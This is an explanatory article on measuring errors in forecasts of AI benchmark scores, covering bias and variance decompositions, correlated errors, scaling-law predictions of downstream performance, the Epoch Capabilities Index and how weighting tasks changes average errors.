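For the four benchmarks, the mean squared error is 152.4, the sum of the squared bias (42.9) and the variance of the errors (109.5). Squared bias makes up 28% of the total. The RMSE is the square root of 152.4, or 12.3 points.

The Economics Network mentions three proportions, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, that come from splitting the squared error in this way. The 28% is the first of them. The other two divide the variance of the errors:

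variance of the errors = (s_f − s_y)² + 2(1 − r) × s_f × s_y

Here s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. The survey's forecasts had a standard deviation of 17.1 points and the outcomes 16.8, so the first term is close to zero. The second term accounts for almost all of the remaining 72% of the mean squared error. The respondents were right about how widely the scores would spread but wrong about which benchmark would get which score. They expected SWE-bench Verified to finish 26 points above Cybench, and it finished about a point below.

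In a sample report from Estima, which makes statistical software, the misses by contrast did not cancel. ME and MAE are both 2.47, so every miss was in the same direction. The bias share of the squared error is 97%, so adding a constant to those forecasts would have removed nearly all of that error. Polasek's *Forecast Evaluations for Multiple Time Series* extends Theil's method to several series at once.

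Adding a constant to every forecast would have helped the survey's respondents much less. A constant of 6.55 points would have reduced ME to 0 and RMSE from 12.3 to 10.5, but MAE only from 10.1 to 9.75, and no other constant would have reduced MAE further. The miss on SWE-bench Verified would have nearly doubled, to 13.65 points. Respondents also had no way of knowing the right constant in advance.

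The same algebra works for the sizes of the errors. An error and its absolute value have the same square, so replacing each error with its absolute value in the derivation gives

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on checking ocean forecasts, uses this identity to explain why a few very large errors affect RMSE more than MAE. For the survey, 152.4 = 102.0 + 50.4, so about a third of the mean squared error comes from variation in the size of the misses. Since a variance can't be negative, RMSE is never smaller than MAE. Together with the earlier inequality, this gives |ME| ≤ MAE ≤ RMSE. The survey's values are 6.55, 10.1 and 12.3.

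The variances in the two formulas are different quantities. With errors of +10 and −10, the variance of the errors is 100, because each is 10 away from the average of 0, but the variance of the absolute errors is 0. MAE itself is harder to split than its square. Robeson and Willmott, in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, propose dividing MAE into three parts, the first of which is bias.

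### ME as a fraction of MAE

Dividing ME by MAE gives a number between −1 and 1 that measures how one-sided the misses were, with 0 meaning that the total error is split evenly between forecasts above and below the outcome. For the survey, it is −6.55/10.1, or −0.65. The ratio equals (P − N)/(P + N), so −0.65 means that forecasts below the outcome account for 82% of the total error and the one forecast above it for 18%.

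Bias can account for less than half of the mean squared error even when the ratio is high. The Economics Network gives two sets of forecasts with the same ME and MAE. All the errors in both sets have the same sign, so the ratio has its maximum size in each. If each set has seven errors, as the published averages imply, squared bias is 79% of the mean squared error in the set with fairly even misses and 27% in the set with one very large miss.

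Demand forecasters use a close relative of the ratio, the tracking signal:

tracking signal = (sum of the errors) / MAE = n × ME / MAE

*Error measures* gives the rule of thumb that forecasts have become biased if the signal consistently falls outside the range from −4 to 4. The signal for the four benchmarks is −26.2/10.1, or −2.6, which is inside the range. But four tasks could never produce a signal outside it, since the signal is then four times ME/MAE, which can't exceed 1 in size. With many tasks, the limits become too strict. For 25 independent, normally distributed errors with no bias, the signal would be outside the range about half the time. The rule suits a warehouse that recalculates the signal every month and checks whether it stays outside the range, but not a batch of tasks that all end on the same day.

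Kourentzes and colleagues propose a bias coefficient that also runs from −1 to 1. They take the square root of each error's size, which reduces the influence of the largest misses. They then add up the roots for positive and negative errors separately, use the two totals as the sides of a right-angled triangle, and rescale the triangle's angle to get the coefficient. For the survey, the coefficient is −0.63, close to ME/MAE. For the errors −10, 2, 2, 3 and 3, it is about +0.4, even though ME is 0. Those forecasts count as biased high only if one large miss should not fully offset four small ones.

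Both measures have no units, but they depend on the scale the scorer chose. In log-odds, ME/MAE for the four benchmarks is about −0.5.

### How much one task can matter

With only four tasks, leaving out any one of them changes the averages considerably.

| Benchmarks included | ME (points) | MAE (points) | ME/MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −6.55 | 10.1 | −0.65 |
| Without Cybench | −2.1 | 6.8 | −0.30 |
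| Without OSWorld | −4.5 | 9.3 | −0.49 |
| Without FrontierMath | −8.5 | 13.2 | −0.64 |
| Without SWE-bench Verified | −11.1 | 11.1 | −1.00 |

Dropping Cybench reduces ME by two-thirds and MAE by one-third, so the claim that respondents underestimated progress on benchmarks depends heavily on this one test of hacking skills. Dropping SWE-bench Verified removes the only positive error, so no errors cancel and ME and MAE become equal in size.

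The questionnaire's starting score for Cybench was 10 points too low, which is a reason to doubt the result. If respondents had known the correct score and raised their forecasts by the same 10 points, the Cybench error would have been −10, the ME −4.05 and the MAE 7.6.

A scorer who leaves out Cybench altogether removes the questionnaire's mistake but discards too much, because at least some of the 20-point miss was probably a real surprise about what the models could do. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a review the organisers published partway through the year, reports that OpenAI's models had improved quickly on the company's own set of professional hacking exercises. The scores were 23% for o1, 58% for o3 and 70% for Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. The organisers already expected the two newer systems to beat o1 on Cybench by a wide margin.

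### More tasks with independent errors

Adding tasks makes the averages less dependent on any one task, but it affects ME and MAE differently. Suppose a forecaster has no bias and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 12 points, close to the survey's RMSE. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has a variance of n × 12². Dividing the sum by n gives an ME with a standard deviation of 12/√n, which is 2.4 points for 25 tasks.

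MAE doesn't shrink this way. Brassington shows that for unbiased, normally distributed errors, MAE is about √(2/π), or 0.8, times RMSE. Here that is 9.6 points, whether there are 4 tasks or 400. More tasks only make the MAE steadier. With 25 tasks, it will typically be within about 1.5 points of 9.6.

A forecaster who is nearly 10 points off on a typical task can therefore have a mean error (ME) close to zero just by making many forecasts. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or computing power. It could likewise predict the average score on many benchmarks well and still miss on most of them.

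*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States between 1998 and 2014. Each error was the Republican candidate's share in the poll minus their share of the vote. The errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls as a whole favoured neither party, but the RMSE was about 3.5 percentage points.

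The researchers give two possible explanations for this pattern. Individual polls might be unbiased but very noisy, or the polls for each election might lean in one direction, with leans towards the Republicans in some elections cancelling leans towards the Democrats in others. They used a statistical model to separate the two and found substantial noise and substantial shared leans. Ignoring direction, the average lean within an election was about 2 points. Averaging more polls of the same election doesn't remove this lean, because the polls share it. For example, pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and make similar assumptions about who will vote.

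### Correlated errors and the effective number of tasks

Forecasts of AI progress can share an error in much the same way. If models generally improve faster than people expected, most benchmark scores will end up above their forecasts. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the survey's benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks reflect a common underlying capability. A surprise in that capability would push all the forecast errors in the same direction, though correlated scores don't prove that the errors are correlated.

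To see how much this matters, let every error have variance σ² and every pair of errors have correlation ρ, so that each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum of the errors by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of ME = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

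If the errors on 25 tasks each have a standard deviation of 12 points and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of ME is 144 × 8.2/25, or 47.2. Its standard deviation is therefore 6.9 points, nearly three times the 2.4 points for independent errors.

For m independent errors, the variance of ME would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of tasks:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

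Here m is 25/8.2, or about 3. For measuring bias, the 25 tasks are worth only as much as three independent ones.

| Tasks | Standard deviation of ME, independent errors | Standard deviation of ME, correlation 0.3 | Effective number of tasks, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

In *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009) derive the same formula for groups of related measurements and show that m can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a small correlation can matter a lot when the groups are large. One of their examples combines two trials of ovarian cancer treatments, with 793 patients in total. The correlation between patients in the same trial is only 0.038, but for estimating average survival, the 793 patients provide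 about as much information as 49 independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) reach a similar conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They describe the upper limits on the precision of information combined from sources with related errors as "remarkably low".

The limit of 1/ρ assumes that every pair of errors is equally correlated. Faes and colleagues also consider measurements in a sequence, where the correlation falls with distance. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5 and it halves with each further step, 100 measurements give as much information about the mean as 34 independent ones. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 100 measurements give only as much as just under 2. A scorer who wants to estimate bias should therefore add tasks that differ from the existing ones, or forecasts from other years, before adding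 a tenth programming benchmark.

Correlation doesn't change the expected MAE of 9.6 points, because each error on its own varies as much as before. But MAE now differs more from year to year. One can think of each error as the sum of a surprise shared by all the tasks, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and a part specific to each task. With many tasks, MAE would be about 8 points in a year with no shared surprise and about 14 in a year when the shared surprise was twice its standard deviation.

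A large ME over many tasks may therefore reflect only one unusual year. For the survey's four benchmarks, an unbiased forecaster with the same assumed spread would have an ME with a standard deviation of 6 points if the errors were independent and 8.3 points if their correlation was 0.3. An ME of −6.55 is unremarkable in either case, and a significance test that ignored the correlation would overstate how surprising it is.

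Four errors from a single year can't establish the correlation, but correlations well above zero do occur in polling. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated the correlation between the polling biases for different offices in the same state and found values from 0.39 to 0.50. At 0.45, the races for president, senator and governor in one state would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent races.

### When cancelled errors do no harm

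The signed average is the right measure for someone who cares only about a total. The survey's revenue question asked for the combined revenue of three companies. If a respondent had expected $3 billion too much from OpenAI and $3 billion too little from Anthropic, the total would still have been right. The two mistakes might not matter to someone estimating how much the three companies together could spend on computer chips, but they would matter to an investor in Anthropic.

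A practical test is whether a surplus on one task can make up for a shortfall on another. In the example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 units a month. One forecaster always predicts 11, and another is always half a unit too low. If a shop orders exactly the forecast amount every month and the product keeps, the unit left over from a slow month covers the shortage in the next busy one, so the forecasts of 11 satisfy all the demand. The second forecaster's shortages add up to 5 units over the ten months, even though that forecaster's MAE is half as large.

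If the product is fresh bread, unsold units can't be kept for the next month. Over the ten months, forecasting 11 leaves the shop with 5 unsold units and 5 missed sales, while the second forecaster's biased forecasts lead to 5 missed sales and no unsold units. If an unsold unit costs as much as a missed sale, the biased forecasts are better. This ranking is the opposite of the one for a product that can be stored, even though the forecast errors are the same.

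Extra votes in one city can offset missing votes in another city in the same US state, but not in a different state, because a presidential election depends on who wins each state. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recount that in 2016 Donald Trump did about 2 points better than forecast and lost the national popular vote, but won the presidency by winning nearly all the important swing states. An accurate forecast of the national vote would not have been enough to predict the winner.

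A shared error doesn't matter if the user only wants to know about a change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias in the polls disappears when the question is whether a candidate is gaining or losing support. If forecasts of a benchmark score are 6 points too low in two successive years, the forecast of the gain between them is exactly right. Correlation between errors, which makes an average less reliable, makes a forecast of change more reliable. The difference between two errors has a standard deviation of σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. With σ at 12 points, this is 17.0 points for independent errors and 14.2 for errors with a correlation of 0.3.

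Benchmark scores have no natural total, so the case for averaging their signed errors is weaker. Averaging them is reasonable if a reader treats the four benchmarks as rough measurements of one general capability. Misses in opposite directions may then be mostly quirks of the tests, and the ME of −6.55 roughly estimates how far the general level exceeded expectations. But a security team preparing for attacks by AI systems needs to know about hacking in particular. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified doesn't help that team prepare.

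The signed average is also misleading for work that needs several skills at once. An AI system doing research on its own may have to write code and operate a computer, and if it can't write the code, being unusually good with a mouse and keyboard won't help much. The problem is clearest with the revenue and public-concern forecasts, because more public concern than forecast can't make up for a shortfall in a company's revenue.

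## Predicting an average score and predicting each task

The survey's respondents forecast each benchmark separately. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores, their forecasts averaged 62.5% and the outcomes averaged about 69%. Someone who cared only about the average could have forecast it directly, without considering which benchmark would have the highest score. AI developers can also predict either the average or each score when they use small, cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform, and several research groups have measured how well each approach works.

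### From training to loss, and from loss to score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The overall loss is the average over many tokens.

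Loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text, while a benchmark score can stay flat for a long time and then jump. Scaling laws for scores therefore often work in two steps. The loss formula predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers train a set of small models, measure their losses and choose the five constants that fit best.

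A score formula then converts the loss into a score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used one for the error rate, the share of answers a model gets wrong:

error rate = ε − c × exp(−γL)

A model with a very high loss has an error rate close to ε, and the error rate drops faster and faster as the loss comes down. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used an S-shaped curve for the share of correct answers on a single task:

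score = b + a / (1 + exp[−k(L − L₀)])

Here b is the score of a model that guesses, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss halfway up the curve, and k is a negative number that sets the steepness.

A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. The S-shaped curve is steepest at L₀, where its slope has size a|k|/4. If guessing gives 25%, the maximum is 100% and k is −8, then overestimating the loss by 0.05 near L₀ makes the predicted score about 7.5 points too low. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error makes almost no difference. A law can therefore seem accurate on tasks where the large model scores close to the maximum and inaccurate on tasks where it scores about halfway between guessing and the maximum.

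Predicting scores directly from N and D, without first predicting the loss, doesn't necessarily help. Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points on average when they tried it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results with a different one-step formula, in which the logarithm of the score follows a power law in compute as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The choice of formula may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

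### One average and four single tasks

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. For each collection, they fitted the score formula to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much computing power to train as the six small models together. They predicted its average error rate over 17 tasks and its error rate on each of four single tasks, and reported the size of each miss as a percentage of the actual error rate.

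| Training text | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The forecasts of the average were off by 0.05% to 2.94%, and the forecasts of single tasks by 1.9% to 82%. Expressing misses as a percentage of the error rate exaggerates some of this difference. If a model gets 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 80% of that error rate is 24 percentage points, or 34% of the model's 70% score.

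The table also doesn't establish that single-task errors cancelled. Gadre and colleagues fitted a curve to the average itself and never averaged the single-task forecasts. The table gives the sizes of the errors but not their directions, and it covers only three of the 17 tasks, since OpenBookQA, which it also lists, isn't one of them.

The two approaches would agree exactly if every task had the same γ. Fitting ε and c by least squares would then be a linear regression of the error rate on exp(−γL), and the regression line for an average of several quantities is the average of their separate lines. The signed error of the forecast for the average would therefore equal the mean signed error of the single-task forecasts. This equality no longer holds when γ differs between tasks.

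The 0.05% error was also partly luck. When the researchers removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. When they kept all six models in the fit and used the same method to predict the average for a smaller model trained on far more text, the error was 3.6%. An error of a few percent more fairly describes how well the method predicts the average.

The selection of tasks was also favourable. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above random guessing. The result therefore applies to tasks on which small models have made some progress.

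There is good reason to expect an average to be more predictable than its parts. Suppose that a hundred tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at some amount of computing power, and that the jumps are evenly spaced. The average then rises one percentage point at a time, and a straight line predicts it well, although the line doesn't show which task will jump next. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. As the number of tasks grows, their average approaches a smooth S-shaped curve even if individual tasks move in jumps, provided that the irregularities average out and the tasks' own curves line up closely enough.

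The argument doesn't apply to errors that the tasks share. Gadre and colleagues' method uses the same predicted loss for every score forecast, so a loss forecast that is too high makes the score forecasts too low on all the tasks.

### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on each task separately. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training data for each size. They used the ladder to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the two large models combined.

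They used a separate loss for each task instead of the loss on general text. A task's loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answers. All eight tasks were multiple-choice, and a model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability. The average absolute error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four tasks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores.

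These results can't be compared directly with those of Gadre and colleagues. Bhagia and colleagues also published relative errors, but they divided by the score instead of the error rate.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, they tested the score formula alone, using the true loss, and also tested both formulas together. They added Winogrande and BoolQ, two tasks they had left out of the main eight because the results were noisy.

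| Task | Noise in the task loss | Miss with the true loss | Miss with the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.0115 | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
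| PIQA | 0.0019 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

On four of the ten tasks, the forecast was closer to the actual score when it used the predicted loss than when it used the true loss. On those tasks, the errors in the predicted loss and the score formula must have pushed the forecast in opposite directions. Because such errors can cancel, a close forecast for a single task doesn't prove that both formulas were right. On ARC-Challenge, both errors pushed the forecast in the same direction.

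Forecasters might use the noise column to tell in advance which tasks will be hard to predict. A model's results fluctuate between checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The column gives the standard deviation of the task loss over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model. Bhagia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between this noise and the miss with the true loss.

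That correlation depends almost entirely on Winogrande, which has both the most noise and the largest miss. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. A forecaster would have to use the predicted loss, and the misses from those forecasts correlate with noise at only about 0.32 across all ten tasks. Noise in a small model is a reasonable warning sign, but ten tasks are too few to show that it is a reliable one.

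The researchers also tried other measures of loss. Using the loss on general text from C4 reduced the error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Picking the better loss for each task after seeing the outcomes would make the method look more accurate than it is. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the task's own loss as a general rule. The errors were larger when they used the same ladder to predict scores for a 32-billion-parameter model.

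### Averages that are harder to predict

A later study found that forecasts for averages aren't always more accurate than forecasts for single tasks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the ladder method to predict the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks and on several averages of them. The forecast for the average of all 30 missed by 2.3% of the actual score. The forecasts for four single benchmarks were closer: AutoBencher (0.2%), Social IQa (0.4%), PIQA (0.5%) and HellaSwag (1.4%).

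Forecasts of the average score on similar tasks varied widely in accuracy. They missed by 0.8% for 19 knowledge tests, 29.5% for four programming tests and 46% for six mathematics tests. An average of separate forecasts can't miss by a larger percentage than the worst of them. Forecasts for the two mathematics tests with published results missed by 11.9% and 38.6%, so either the forecast for another of the six missed by at least 46% or fitting a curve directly to the average added to the error.

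Small models solve very few of these mathematics and programming problems, so their scores contain little information about how a larger model will do. If the resulting forecasts all miss in the same direction, averaging them doesn't cancel the errors. Heineman and colleagues got much better results by forecasting the loss on the correct answers instead of the score. The error for the mathematics average fell from 46% to 5%. But a user who wants to know how many problems the model will solve still has to convert that loss into a score.

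Heineman and colleagues also measured noise, this time as the fluctuation in the large model's score over its last 30 checkpoints. This fluctuation had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast error across the 30 tasks, which is better evidence than the earlier study's ten tasks. They suggest treating it as a rough floor for the error. If a score moves by a point between checkpoints, a forecast within a tenth of a point was partly lucky. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of a model with about a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints.

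### Decision accuracy

A developer often doesn't need the large model's exact score. The question may be which of two collections of text to train it on. The developer can train a small model on each collection and choose the one that gives the better small model. Decision accuracy measures how often this works:

decision accuracy = (pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order) / (all pairs)

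Heineman and colleagues calculated it with models trained on 25 collections of text, which make 300 pairs. Random choices would be right about half the time.

A benchmark can be good for choosing and poor for forecasting, or the reverse. When Heineman and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers as the measure, small models picked the better collection 94.5% of the time on ARC-Challenge, where the forecast error was 8.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast error was only 0.6%, but the small models picked the better collection just 65.8% of the time. The average of all 30 tasks was similar, with a forecast error of 1.0% and a decision accuracy of 68.9%. (The two measures come from different experiments. The choices concerned models with a billion parameters, and the forecasts concerned the 13-billion model.)

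The two measures can diverge because an error shared by two options doesn't affect the choice between them, just as a shared error doesn't affect a forecast of change. Small errors can still lead to the wrong choice. If two options are forecast to score 50% and 51% but the large models score 51% and 50%, each forecast is off by only one point, but the choice is wrong. The gap between the options matters as much as the noise. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the spread of scores among comparable models. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

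### Tasks with irregular curves

All these methods assume that a task's score follows a regular curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had started with. Only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

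Lourie and colleagues sorted curves by shape and did not measure forecast errors, so the 39% is not a success rate. A task whose scores stay flat and then rise sharply doesn't fit a straight line, but the S-shaped curve of Bhagia and colleagues may fit it well once the small models' scores have begun to rise. Some forecasts for the 18 regular tasks could also be poor, since a curve that closely fits the small models' scores can still predict a large model's score badly.

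The shape also depends on how researchers run the test. CommonsenseQA scores followed a smooth curve in one group's data but rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who used a version with fewer answer options. Gadre and colleagues still closely predicted the average over 17 tasks that included CommonsenseQA, so an average can be predictable even when the scores on one of its tasks are irregular.

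Forecasters do worst on tasks where small models score close to zero, since there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints of varying helpfulness, so that even small ones solve some problems, and studying how scores rise with the level of help. The researchers predicted a much larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. A standard scaling law based on the same small models was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to a tenth of the large model's computing power reduced that error only to 12 points.

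Across three benchmarks and several families of models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The GSM8K result may help explain the large errors in forecasts of average scores on hard tasks, since standard laws could give forecasts that are too low for all of those tasks.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean absolute error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for S-shaped curves. This is probably an easier problem than predicting the scores of a model that nobody has begun to train, because the network has earlier scores to work from.

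The loss formula can also give unstable forecasts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted it repeatedly to different samples of 128 training runs. The fits agreed for models close in size to those in the samples but diverged for much larger ones, mainly because the estimates of E varied widely. As with scores, a pooled error can hide larger errors for some models. On the most expensive runs tested in *Skaling* (2026), the standard loss formula was off by a little over 2% overall but by 3.5% for models with a near-ideal balance of size and data, the balance many developers aim for.

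Even a perfect loss forecast would leave some uncertainty about scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on benchmarks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that equal loss does mean equal ability when the models have the same training data. If so, a developer can use loss alone to compare model designs trained on the same data, but not to choose between collections of training text.

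### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters outside the AI laboratories rarely know a future model's size or training data. They can instead forecast a published index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

A plain average of scores would not work well for this purpose, because different models take different tests and older tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the alternative behind the index. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

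score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In log-odds, the formula is a straight line, α(C − D). Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that minimized the squared errors in the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer statistical method for fitting the same formula.

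Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero of the index is arbitrary and percentage errors are meaningless. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 at its medium setting. On this scale, a forecast of 150 against an outcome of 155 is 3% too low. Subtracting 130 from every score on the index would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, and the same forecast would be 20 against 25, or 20% too low. Index points are a better unit for errors, and a forecaster can also convert them into months of progress.

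### From the index to a single benchmark

A forecaster can convert an index forecast into a benchmark forecast by putting the forecast value of C into the formula with that benchmark's difficulty and slope. The same capability can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. In data from Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142 and scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems, but 19% on FrontierMath.

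The effect of an error in the index also varies with a benchmark's slope and difficulty. Suppose the index forecast is 155 and the outcome is 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per index point, the implied score is 73% and the actual score is 50%, a miss of 23 points. With a slope of 0.05, the implied score is 56% and the miss is only 6 points. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.2, both scores are above 99.9% and the miss is negligible. All three forecasts are still too high, because an error in the index pushes every implied score in the same direction.

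The difficulty and slope are also estimates, and they are least reliable for new benchmarks. When almost every model scores close to zero, the data come only from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make the implied forecasts too low. FrontierMath, which the survey asked about, would have been one of these benchmarks, since its best score was 2% when the survey opened.

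### What a correct index forecast can hide

A model's index value is a compromise between its results on different benchmarks. In the least-squares version, apart from a small penalty that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, the best-fitting C for a model satisfies

sum over benchmarks of α × p(1 − p) × (p − actual score) = 0

where p is the score that the formula gives. The model's own errors therefore have to cancel once they are weighted. Suppose a model scores 70% on one benchmark and 30% on another, and the two have the same difficulty and slope. The index puts the model at 50% on both. Someone who forecast its index value perfectly would be 20 points too low on one benchmark and 20 points too high on the other.

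A real model can do better or worse on a benchmark than its overall capability implies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. In a separate analysis they cite, two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One resembles the index, and the other combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

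How much this matters depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), so models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others. Some of that agreement probably exists because newer models beat older ones on nearly everything, which does little to help predict whether next year's best model will be stronger at programming or mathematics. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. It did much worse on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, and Ho and colleagues advise checking for such cases before using the index to forecast a single benchmark. Extending that benchmark's own trend may work better.

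Separate indices for mathematics, programming and other fields recover some of the detail. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. A forecaster who predicted 155 for both would be right about the general index and 5 points too low for mathematics. These indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales each index to match the general one.

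The index also describes one model at a time, whereas survey respondents predicted the best score by any system. The record on each benchmark may belong to a different model, and it can't be lower than the score of the model with the highest index value. Some records, like the one on OSWorld, come from agents that make several attempts. A forecaster who converted even a perfect forecast of the highest index value into benchmark scores would therefore tend to underestimate the records.

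## Choosing weights and groups of tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula to decide how much each benchmark counts. Someone who averages forecast errors has to make that decision directly. Even a plain average involves a choice, since it gives every row of the table the same weight, and the number of rows on a subject may reflect only how many questions somebody thought of writing about it. With weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative, the mean signed error (ME) becomes

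weighted ME = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

### An overall error that changes sign

Suppose a forecaster answers seven questions about four benchmarks. Four of the questions are about benchmark A, perhaps because the organisers asked separately about four companies' best scores on it. The errors below are invented, in percentage points.

| Category | Benchmark | Error on each question | Benchmark average |
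|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | +9, +9, +7, +7 | +8 |
| Mathematics | B | −16 | −16 |
| Mathematics | C | −12 | −12 |
| Computer use | D | +3 | +3 |

The scorer can give equal weight to each question, each benchmark or each category.

| Equal weight for each | Mean signed error | Median signed error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | +1 | +7 | 9 |
| Benchmark | −4.25 | −4.5 | 9.75 |
| Category | −1 | +3 | 8.3 |

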